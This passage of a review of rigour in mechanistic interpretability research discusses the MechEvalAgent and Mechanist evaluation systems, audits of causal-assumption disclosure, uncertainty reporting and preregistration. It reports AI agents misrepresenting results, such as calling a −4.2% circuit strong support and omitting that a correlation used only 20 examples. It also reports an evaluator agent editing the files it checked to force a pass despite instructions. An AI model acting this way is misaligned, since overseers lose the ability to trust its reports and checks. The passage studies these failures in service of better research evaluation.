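An AI agent trying to replicate the Mary circuit found a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance, but the agent still wrote in its report that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Another report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it was based on only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. The human projects had problems too, such as missing code for some of the published experiments.

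These rates are weak evidence about interpretability papers in general, because two thirds of the projects came from AI agents. The procedure also favoured finding faults, because Bai and colleagues ran the system three times and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs.

MechEvalAgent's judgments matched those of human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found and reported 51 others. When it could read the code but not run it, or could read only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. An evaluation usually took it under 30 minutes for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human ones, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average.

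The evidence for the system's accuracy is limited because only one expert assessed each project, and all three experts were among the paper's authors. They rated the system's assessments highly, but independent experts might have disagreed about some of the 51 additional problems. Early versions of the system also sometimes edited the files they were checking to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and say that passing does not guarantee good research.

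Some developers now include such checks in AI systems that do interpretability research. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a separate agent tests whether a conclusion holds when the method, data or model changes. To assess how reliably the system runs experiments, they had it reproduce 16 existing papers, and human experts and another AI model scored the reproductions.

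### Practices that remain rare

Few papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* audited ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. By the audit's criteria, none included a test that could falsify its claim, though three included a partial one. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the further assumptions needed.

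One person coded these papers, which were not a random sample. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but it adds little evidence because its two coders saw only basic details such as titles and abstracts, and could have missed a section in the main text.

Papers now report uncertainty more often, partly because machine-learning conferences ask about it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), for example, states in its checklist that it reports standard errors and confidence intervals. These usually describe variation between prompts or runs. They don't show how much the result would change with another ablation or search method, and that sensitivity was the larger problem for many circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting the range of explanations that fit the data and how much error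 remains in the best one.

Ordinary confidence intervals can also mislead if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks. It also recommends correcting for multiple comparisons when scanning many components, a step the dead-salmon analysis lacked.

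Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing the results, seems to be even rarer. Mahale's grid is one example, but nobody appears to have counted how many interpretability studies were preregistered.

Stricter standards could discourage exploratory work, since researchers often don't know what to measure until they have looked inside a network. Lan and colleagues respond that guidelines should set only minimal requirements and change as researchers learn more. The burden also depends on the stage of the project. Someone examining unfamiliar attention heads would gain little from a fixed plan. Once they believe that 26 of those heads perform a task, they can choose the prompts, ablation and passing score before running a final test, with little extra work.
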